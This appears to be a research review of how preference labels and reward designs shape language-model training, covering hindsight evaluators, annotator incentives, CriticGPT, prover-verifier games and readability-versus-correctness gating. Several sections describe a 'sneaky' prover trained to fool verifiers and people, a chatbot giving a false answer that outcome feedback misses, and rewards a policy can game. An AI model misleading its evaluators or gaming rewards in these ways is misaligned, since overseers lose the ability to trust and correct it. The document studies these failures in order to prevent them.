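A developer who collected only end-of-conversation ratings would have thought the two chatbots equally good. However, the participants were shopping to requirements set by the researchers, spent none of their own money, and learned the outcome within minutes.

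The training itself used no human feedback. To check the simulated evaluator, Liang and colleagues compared its choices with the majority choice of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and all ten matched. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because an evaluator that agreed with the majority only three quarters of the time would match all ten about once in 18 attempts.

When an evaluator believes a confident but false claim, hindsight corrects the error only if the outcome shows that the claim is false. In one failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model, which did have adjustable racks, so an evaluator who learns only about the purchased item has no reason to rate the answer lower. Liang and colleagues describe the chatbot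 as withholding information, but its answer was also false. Showing the evaluator all three products would have revealed the error.

Some consequences also take longer to appear than anyone can wait or simulate. If the evaluator sees N steps ahead, the consequences that remain unseen can change the difference in value between two chatbots by at most

`γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)`

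where γ, a number below 1, is how much each step counts compared with the one before. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the evaluator sees 50 steps ahead. If γ is 0.9, the limit is about 0.05 out of a possible 10. If γ is 0.99, it is about 60 out of a possible 100, and the guarantee is nearly useless. A customer can check a television's resolution on the first day, but may need years to find out whether a course was worth taking.

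### What students say helps them learn

People can also use the output for its intended purpose. Before the study of plans, *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (Balepur et al., 2024) compared students' opinions of memory aids with how quickly the students learned. The aids link a new word to a familiar one that sounds similar. For "benevolent", the familiar word might be "benefit", with the explanation that a boss who gives employees benefits is kind.

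Over three months, 45 students, paid $50 each, used a flashcard app to learn vocabulary for a graduate admissions exam. A language model had written two mnemonics for each word. When students got a word wrong, the app showed them one of the two, which they rated from 1 to 5, and brought the word back until they got it right. The app counted the attempts, and the learning label went to the mnemonic with fewer attempts on average. When students got a word right, they saw both mnemonics and chose the one they thought would better help them learn.

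| Labels compared, leaving out ties | Agreement | Pairs of mnemonics |
|---|---|---|
| Choices and ratings | 67.5% | 80 |
| Ratings and learning | 50.7% | 73 |
| Choices and learning | 40.7% | 59 |

The lowest figure means that students' choices matched the learning label for 24 of 59 pairs. This suggests that students can't tell which mnemonics teach well. It doesn't show that they prefer ones that teach badly, because coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about one time in five. A student's rating also hardly predicted how many attempts that student would need (correlation −0.06).

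The learning labels are noisy too. Each pair averaged only 3.6 labels of a given kind, and the researchers didn't correct for differences in students' ability, though they later did for plans. The students who chose between mnemonics had also just defined the word correctly, so they were judging what would help somebody who didn't know it.

Balepur and colleagues decided against training on learning labels alone, because a bizarre or offensive mnemonic can still be memorable. They assumed that each mnemonic has a hidden effectiveness that influences all three kinds of label, and estimated the values that best explained the data. For learning, effectiveness raises p, the chance of a correct answer on each attempt. The average number of attempts is 1/p, so a mnemonic with a p of 0.25 takes four attempts on average. They used the mnemonic with the higher estimated effectiveness as the chosen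 response for DPO.

This method broke 117 ties in the students' choices and supplied labels for 12 pairs where students had made no choice. The resulting model won 28% of comparisons against a model trained on choices alone and lost 18%. But GPT-4 stood in for the students and judged overall quality, so these results don't show that the new mnemonics teach better. A single effectiveness score also makes an appealing mnemonic look more effective for teaching than it is. That suits a developer who values both appeal and learning but misleads one who wants only learning.

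### The price of an outcome

The study of plans needed more than 4,000 attempts to label 300 pairs. Suppose one plan works for 60% of people and another for 50%. A developer needs nearly 400 people per plan to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the success rates are 80% and 50%, fewer than 40 people per plan are enough.

However, a developer doesn't have to determine which plan is better in every pair. If a different person tries each plan and only one plan succeeds, it will be the 60% plan three times out of five. A label that is right 60% of the time is weak evidence about one pair, but the errors don't depend on how the plans read, so a reward model can average them out over thousands of pairs.

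This works only if the developer assigns plans to people at random. When users pick their own, skilled users may favour terse plans and then succeed because of their skill, and the reward model will learn to reward terseness. Item response theory can correct for skill, but only if each person tries many outputs.

Choosing which outcome to measure is also difficult. The number of attempts on a flashcard measures short-term learning, but a mnemonic that works in one session may be useless a month later. The mnemonics paper warns that a news model trained to win clicks may spread misinformation, and that rewarding time spent on an advertisement may produce addictive content. Developers can easily measure clicks and viewing time, but these can be as poor a measure of the objective as the preferences of an annotator who likes tidy code.

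### More time and a model's critique

Annotators who judge by reading can do better with more time, but only up to a point. The contractors in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) spent a median of about 50 minutes reviewing each piece of code. They could run it and look things up, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python. Even so, ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to write critiques, each found far more of the bugs that OpenAI had paid people to insert. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, followed by gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

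OpenAI studied code but wanted a method for open-ended tasks with no automatic check. To train CriticGPT, a model that critiques ChatGPT's answers, contractors added a subtle bug to one of those answers and described it as if they had found it in a review. They then rated several critiques of the altered answer. OpenAI trained a reward model on the ratings and used the reward model's scores to train CriticGPT. Because the contractors knew about at least one real bug, they could reward a critique for finding it instead of relying on how convincing it sounded. When the answers were left unaltered, contractors agreed with each other less, and training produced worse critics.

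Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model alone. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated "flawless", mostly in non-code tasks.

A critique helps an annotator who would otherwise miss an error for lack of time or knowledge. It helps less when the critic misses the error too. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments but seldom added their own, so everyone who uses it could miss the same errors when labeling. An imaginary bug could also lead an annotator to reject a correct program that is hard to follow, such as the loop for the second-largest value. These results concern the quality of written reviews, and an annotator with a better review may still not pick the working output.

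### Human checks and model labels together

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, provide newer evidence about tools. They collected 40 million public preference pairs for the company Skywork AI and tried to correct the bad labels. Fewer than 20 trained annotators checked a small part of the data. For each pair, a language model first described the task, listed the qualities a good answer should have, and wrote a guideline for judging. Annotators had to check facts with a search engine and use a language model to run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. Each pair took ten seconds to five minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70.

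To find out what made the difference, the researchers had the same annotators work in three conditions and trained reward models on the results. A reward model trained only on the starting data averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks.

| What annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and both answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also the model's description and guideline | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and the full checking rules | 74.2 | +3.2 |

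Each condition used a different set of pairs, and scores from these sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. The 0.4-point gain from reading alone could therefore be chance, but the 3.2-point gain is too large to be explained that way.

The researchers also relabelled the checked pairs in four ways and measured how often each new set of labels agreed with the original human labels. They counted a pair as objective if its label was uncontroversial and as subjective if people might reasonably disagree about it.

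| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

Combining people and models raised agreement over people alone by six points for objective pairs but only one for subjective pairs, where a search engine has fewer facts to check. The percentages measure agreement with the original annotators, not accuracy. Those annotators had used language models and followed guidelines that a model drafted, which gives the combined methods an advantage. The method in the last row also gives a model examples of how people decided similar pairs, which raises agreement whether or not those people were right.

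The researchers also used the human labels to choose which pairs to label automatically. They repeatedly trained a reward model, found the human-checked pairs that it predicted wrongly or with low confidence, and had language models label similar pairs. Each wrong prediction added up to eight similar pairs. A correct prediction added `8 × (1 − p)` pairs, rounded up, where p is the probability that the reward model gave to the human choice. For example, a p of 0.6 added four pairs, and a p of 0.9 added one.

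The resulting eight-billion-parameter reward model got 86.5% of RM-Bench's hard pairs right, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. An earlier Skywork model of the same size scored 49.3%. The quantity of training data changed along with its quality, so better labels may not explain the whole improvement. Still, the result shows that a reward model trained on preference labels can largely avoid this bias.

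Errors that the annotators share are harder to remove. In the final stage, which handled most of the data without human help, the researchers kept an existing label without checking it if their best reward model gave it a probability above 50%. They also filtered pairs with another reward model trained only on the human-checked labels. If the annotators consistently missed faults in readable answers, both models could have learned the mistake and applied it to millions of pairs. The annotators also discarded pairs when they couldn't decide which answer was better, which may have removed some of the cases where a readable answer hides a fault.

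### Teaching annotators the criterion

Better tools don't help an annotator who judges by a different criterion from the one the developer intends. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to change how annotators choose without changing what they value. Their annotators compared short clips of a vehicle that loses one point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching a goal.

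Suppose the vehicle is six moves from the goal and an annotator compares two three-move clips. In the detour clip, the vehicle collects two coins but ends nine moves from the goal. In the direct clip, it collects none but ends three moves away. The detour earns −1 and the direct clip earns −3, so an annotator who adds up the points prefers the detour. But if there are no more coins, the vehicle can reach a total of 44 after the direct clip and only 40 after the detour, so an annotator who judges the quality of the decisions prefers the direct clip. A learning algorithm that assumes annotators add up points will misinterpret this second annotator's choice.

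The researchers tried three remedies. Showing annotators the relevant totals brought their choices close to the intended criterion, but a developer can do this only when the true reward is known. Training annotators to apply the criterion worked about as well, but when they had to apply the training to a new kind of task, they stopped following one of the criteria altogether, perhaps because they were tired. Changing the wording of the question takes much less effort, but it had a significant effect only for some criteria and settings.

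Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most language model training involves single responses, where the criteria they compared no longer differ. Their results therefore suggest only by analogy that clearer instructions would help annotators judge programs or advice. Training annotators also can't help them notice a hidden bug, and if the developer teaches the wrong criterion, the training will make them more consistently wrong.

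### Paying for careful work

An annotator who can do the work may still not bother if careless work pays the same. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who judges some pairs carefully and chooses at random for the rest. The developer wants to pay for care but can't observe it directly.

A common way to check annotators is to compare a sample of their labels with an expert's. This works badly when careful people disagree. If 60% of careful people would choose one output and 40% the other, two careful people agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while someone who guesses at random agrees with the expert 50% of the time on any pair. When careful people split 90 to 10, they agree 82% of the time, so clear cases are much better for telling careful annotators from guessers. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose comparing annotators' answers with their own earlier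 ones, since someone who is guessing will often contradict an earlier answer.

They also compare two kinds of bonus, one that pays a fixed sum to everyone who passes a threshold and one that rises steadily with the annotator's score. Both fall short of what the developer could achieve by observing care directly. If the developer checks 10,000 labels instead of 100, the shortfall shrinks about a hundredfold with the rising bonus and about 14-fold with the threshold bonus, ignoring constants. The rising bonus's advantage depends on annotators being able to adjust their effort gradually. Earlier research found the threshold bonus better when annotators could choose among only a few levels of effort.

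Bonuses of either kind should reduce random label noise, because the model treats every careless label as a coin toss. But an annotator who always picks the tidier program would pass the self-consistency check and earn the full bonus. Comparing the annotator's labels with an expert's wouldn't expose this preference either if the expert judges by reading and misses the same bugs.

To identify this annotator, a developer could include pairs where the more readable output is known to have failed. Unlike the mismatched answers that Hosking and colleagues planted, these pairs would also identify people who read attentively but still choose the wrong output. A few hundred outcome labels could provide enough of these pairs to test every annotator.

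## When does readability deserve a reward, and how can it be kept from displacing correctness?

A developer may want to reward readability for its own sake, because most useful programs need changes after they first run, and whoever makes those changes has to understand the code. Readable code also helps people find faults that the tests missed. The bug in the one-line function is easy to trace but could go unnoticed for years in 300 tangled lines.

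People also supervise language models largely by reading what they write. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, warn that a highly capable but poorly aligned model might write efficient code that people can't follow. A reward based only on test results doesn't discourage this. Readability therefore deserves a reward when somebody will maintain, check or learn from the output, but little or none when only a machine will use it, as with most search queries.

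### Changes that pass the tests but fail review

Tests leave out much of what a software project needs, as METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) shows. A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a project's code, which the project's maintainers accept or reject. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 changes that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

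The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. A single maintainer's decision is therefore a noisy label. METR's averages imply that the maintainers would have accepted about 37% of the AI changes that passed the tests. Dividing by 68% to allow for the noise gives about 55%, so nearly half of the passing changes would still have failed review.

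The maintainers rejected some changes for poor code quality, such as wordy code or a breach of the project's conventions. They found that others didn't fix the problem or broke other code, faults that the tests had missed.

The models had only one attempt, while a human programmer can usually revise a change after feedback. METR expects better prompting would solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better. The maintainers also judged each change separately, so the results don't show whether they would choose readable code that fails over working code that is hard to read.

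### What people's votes reward

In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's votes on code reflect more than correctness. They wrote 30 style and design instructions that a program can check, such as keeping lines under a certain length or limiting the number of branches in a function. They added five instructions to each of about 2,200 programming tasks and tested 31 models. They then compared the results with the models' coding ratings on LMArena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena, which come from over 800,000 votes. For each model they calculated

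`combined score = α × (instructions followed) + (1 − α) × (problems solved)`

where α is the weight on following instructions. The combined score matched the ratings better than either part alone. On everyday programming tasks, the best α was 0.4 for ordinary correlation and 0.7 for rank correlation. Following instructions was the better single predictor of the models' order on these tasks, while correctness was the better one on contest problems.

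A developer can't use these results to decide how to weight a reward. The best α always does at least as well as 0 or 1 on the data used to choose it, and 0.4 and 0.7 are far apart. The results also compare whole models, so they can't show how people voted when the tidier program failed.

Zhong and colleagues found that models solved about 6% fewer everyday tasks on average when given all five style instructions at once, and about 9% fewer when they received the instructions one at a time and were asked to revise their code after each. But Claude 4 Opus solved about 2% more of these tasks with all five instructions than with none, so style requirements don't always make code less reliable.

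### Experts disagree about good style

A developer who wants to reward readable code also has to decide whose idea of readability to use. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, asked 73 experts to compare 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The programs in each pair differed in readability, amount of commenting, how far they divided the code into functions, or how quickly their running time and memory use grew with input size. Three experts rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B), with no neutral option.

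Two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by an average of 1.74 points. If they had chosen among the six ratings at random with equal probability, the average difference would have been 1.94. The experts' actual average difference was 1.93 for commenting and 1.49 for readability. The disagreement about comments could come from guessing, but it could also come from two groups with firm, opposite tastes. In the second case, a reward model trained on their pooled ratings would learn a compromise that may suit neither group. The people who will maintain the code are a better source of labels, or the user can state a preference in the request.

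A language model can't simply replace the experts. GPT-5 gave each of the six ratings about as often as the experts did, but its rating of a given pair was 1.85 points away from the experts' average. Mokhova and colleagues also found cases in which GPT-5 chose a less efficient program because the code looked simpler.

Both programs in each pair were supposed to work, so the study doesn't test readability against correctness. Running the programs is still worthwhile when the question is only about style, because even the paper's example, a program for Fibonacci numbers, crashes on an input of zero instead of rejecting it.

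### Training a model to write solutions people can check

Output can also become harder to read and check when the labels are accurate. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways within one long answer, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. They were slower and less accurate with solutions the model wrote after training than with those it wrote before, especially on problems it couldn't reliably solve.

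To keep solutions checkable, the researchers set up a game between two models. The verifier is a small model that stands in for a person with limited time. The prover is a much larger model that writes solutions, and its prompt tells it to be either helpful or sneaky. Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
2. The prover trains against the verifier. In its helpful role, it earns the most for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In its sneaky role, it earns the most for convincing wrong ones.
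3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start again with fresh copies of both models.

The next verifier learns not to rely on the features that sneaky solutions used to fool the last one. This should push the helpful prover towards solutions in which a mistake would be easy to see. A prover rewarded for convincing the verifier, with no separate reward for correctness, doesn't face this pressure. When Kirchner and colleagues tried this reward, they found no significant improvement in people's judgments, although the test had design flaws.

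Over several rounds of training, the helpful prover became more accurate, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those from before training, and many more of them were correct. But it remained less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%.

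The game also produces a model that is good at misleading people. Contractors got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on, although this result also comes from the flawed pilot study. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky solutions to train critique models, much as OpenAI trained CriticGPT on bugs that contractors had inserted.

The method's success depends on the size of the verifier. It worked when the verifier's initial training took about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's. With a ten-thousandth, the method became unstable. With a verifier as large as the prover, solutions were accurate but hard for people to check. The researchers tested only school maths problems with known answers, and they may not have found the best settings for each size.

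### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that part of the tax arose because the model used its written steps to work out the answer and people used the same steps to check it. They proposed letting the first model reason in any way and training a second model to write up the result.

Kim and Lee built such a system in February 2026. They trained a solver only for correctness and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's solution in a form that a small verifier could check. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's final answer. In its sneaky role, it received the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 school maths problems.

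| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One prover trained for both goals | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. However, the single prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may explain much of its poor result. They also didn't ask people to check any solutions, and report only that the translations generally became shorter and better organised.

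A translation can keep the solver's final answer without following its reasoning, so a reader might approve a sound argument that had nothing to do with how the solver found the answer. The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and in those cases a faithful translator has to present a wrong answer. Although the reward penalises convincing translations of wrong answers, it penalises unconvincing ones more, so training doesn't consistently teach the translator to make wrong answers look weak.

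Rewriting is safer for programs because the developer can run the tests again afterwards. The loop for the second-largest value, for example, could become:

```python
def second_largest(xs):
    values = sorted(set(xs))
    return values[-2] if len(values) > 1 else None
```

Here `set` removes the repeated values before sorting. The function returns 3 for [5, 5, 3], as the loop does, and is nearly as easy to read as the broken one-liner. It does more work than the loop on a very long list, but for most purposes it is the best of the three programs. An annotator comparing the one-liner with the loop had to choose between clarity and correctness only because neither output had both. Sampling more candidates or asking for a rewrite can remove that conflict before anyone labels the outputs.

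### Separate labels for separate qualities

When no output is best in every way, a single label for overall quality doesn't show which qualities the annotator sacrificed for others. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) uses separate labels for correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability (combined with maintainability). Its more than 350,000 pairs come partly from changes that programmers had made to public projects. If several language models agreed that a change had a single purpose, such as making the code easier to read, the new version was labeled as preferred for that quality.

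The researchers then trained reward models that can be told which quality to judge, so the one-liner could get a high score for readability and a low one for correctness. Their eight-billion-parameter model, Themis, picked the preferred program in 91.8% of correctness pairs and 86.1% of readability pairs. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model of the same size scored 87.3% and 75.1%. The comparison favours Themis because over 90% of the readability pairs in the test came from the same kind of project changes as its training data, although from different projects and later dates.

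The instructions made a modest difference. A version trained on the same pairs without them averaged 87.9% over the five qualities. The full model scored 88.2% when the instruction listed every quality and 89.8% when it named only the relevant one.

Separate labels for correctness and readability let a developer change how much each counts without collecting new data. Annotators can still miss bugs, though, and rate a tidy program too highly for correctness. Where tests exist, the correctness label should come from them, and annotators should judge readability.

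A developer can also keep readability from competing with correctness by comparing only outputs that are both correct or both wrong. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) did this to evaluate FunPRM, a method that prompts a model to divide its code into short, documented functions and then picks the best of eight programs. Three computer science researchers compared FunPRM's programs with those of the unassisted model on 200 contest problems. For the 100 problems where both programs were correct, they chose the more readable one. For the 100 where both were wrong, they chose the one that would be easier to fix and reuse. They preferred FunPRM's programs in both groups.

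Zhang and colleagues didn't train on these choices, but a developer could collect training labels in the same way. If both programs pass, choosing the clearer one can't reward a known failure. Asking about ease of fixing also lets the developer give a failed program credit as a good first draft without labeling it correct.

This works only if the tests are thorough enough to show which programs are equally correct. If the one-liner and the loop both passed because no test input repeated the largest value, an annotator would reasonably choose the one-liner, and the developer would record a readability label in favour of a broken program.

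### Weighted scores and gates

Once a developer has separate scores, the simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum. Suppose correctness is 1 or 0, readability ranges from 0 to 1, and

`score = 0.3 × correctness + 0.7 × readability`

If a reward gives 0.3 for correctness and adds 0.7 times readability, a wrong program with a readability of 0.9 scores 0.63, while a correct program with a readability of 0.2 scores only 0.44. A correctness gate reverses this ranking by giving every wrong program 0 and leaving the scores of correct programs unchanged.

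A weighted sum can also rank every correct program above every wrong one if the weight on correctness is above 0.5. But the right ranking isn't enough, because training maximises an average over many tasks. Suppose a policy solves 80% of its tasks, and its correct programs have an average readability of 0.4. It then adopts a style that raises their readability to 0.7 but causes more bugs, so it solves only 70%. With the gate, its average score still rises, from 0.46 to 0.55. Wrong programs score zero, but readability adds so much to the scores of correct ones that the increase outweighs the loss from solving fewer tasks.

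Making readability a small bonus prevents this. If correct programs score `0.9 + 0.1 × readability` and wrong ones score 0, the same change of style lowers the average score from 0.75 to 0.68.

The lowest possible score for a correct program, L, also limits how much accuracy the policy can give up. If the most accurate policy available solves a share p of the tasks, it scores at least L × p on average, so the highest-scoring policy must score at least that much. A policy's average score can't exceed its accuracy, because wrong programs score 0 and no program scores above 1. The highest-scoring policy must therefore solve at least L × p of the tasks. The last column of the table gives this limit for p = 80%, along with the equivalent limit for weighted sums.

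| Reward | Wrong program, readability 0.9 | Correct program, readability 0.2 | Lowest possible accuracy of the best-scoring policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0% |
| Weighted sum, 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 69% |
| Gate, then 0.3 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.44 | 24% |
| Gate, then 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.92 | 72% |

These are worst cases, and a real policy would probably lose much less. They assume that the tests are correct, training finds the best-scoring policy, and there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

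GRPO can also cancel the effect of the small weight, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If all eight programs for a task pass, their scores differ only in readability, and a bonus of 0.1 produces the same advantages as a bonus of 0.7. A developer can avoid this by subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation. It's also sensible to measure accuracy on hidden tests throughout training and stop if it falls below a set limit.

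Gating the readability reward on correctness doesn't always train well. Kirchner and colleagues tried such a gate in their game, giving the helpful prover the verifier's score for a correct solution and −2 for a wrong one. Their main reward was less strict. Any solution that the verifier scored below average got −1, even if it was correct. A solution scored above average got the difference between its score and the average, with the sign flipped if the solution was wrong. A wrong solution that was 0.5 above average therefore got −0.5, a higher reward than the −1 for a correct solution below average.

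The less strict reward nevertheless worked better. With the gate, the verifiers didn't become consistently harder to fool from round to round. The researchers suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to find errors. They also may not have found the best settings for the gate. Unit tests don't learn from the policy's solutions, so the first explanation doesn't apply to them, and the result is weak evidence against using them as a gate.

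### Matching labels to the objective

A developer can often combine several sources of labels, using each for the part of the objective that it measures best.

| Objective | Source of labels |
|---|---|
| A program that only has to work | Tests, including hidden ones |
| A program that a team will maintain | Tests first, then the team's choices among programs that pass |
| A first draft for a programmer to edit | Time needed to finish the task, or judgments of how easy the draft is to fix |
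| A search query | The relevance of the results it retrieves |
| A solution that people must be able to check | Known answers for correctness, and timed human checks of right and wrong solutions for legibility |
| A plan or advice | Results for people who receive it at random |
| A poem, or another matter of taste | Preferences of the intended readers |
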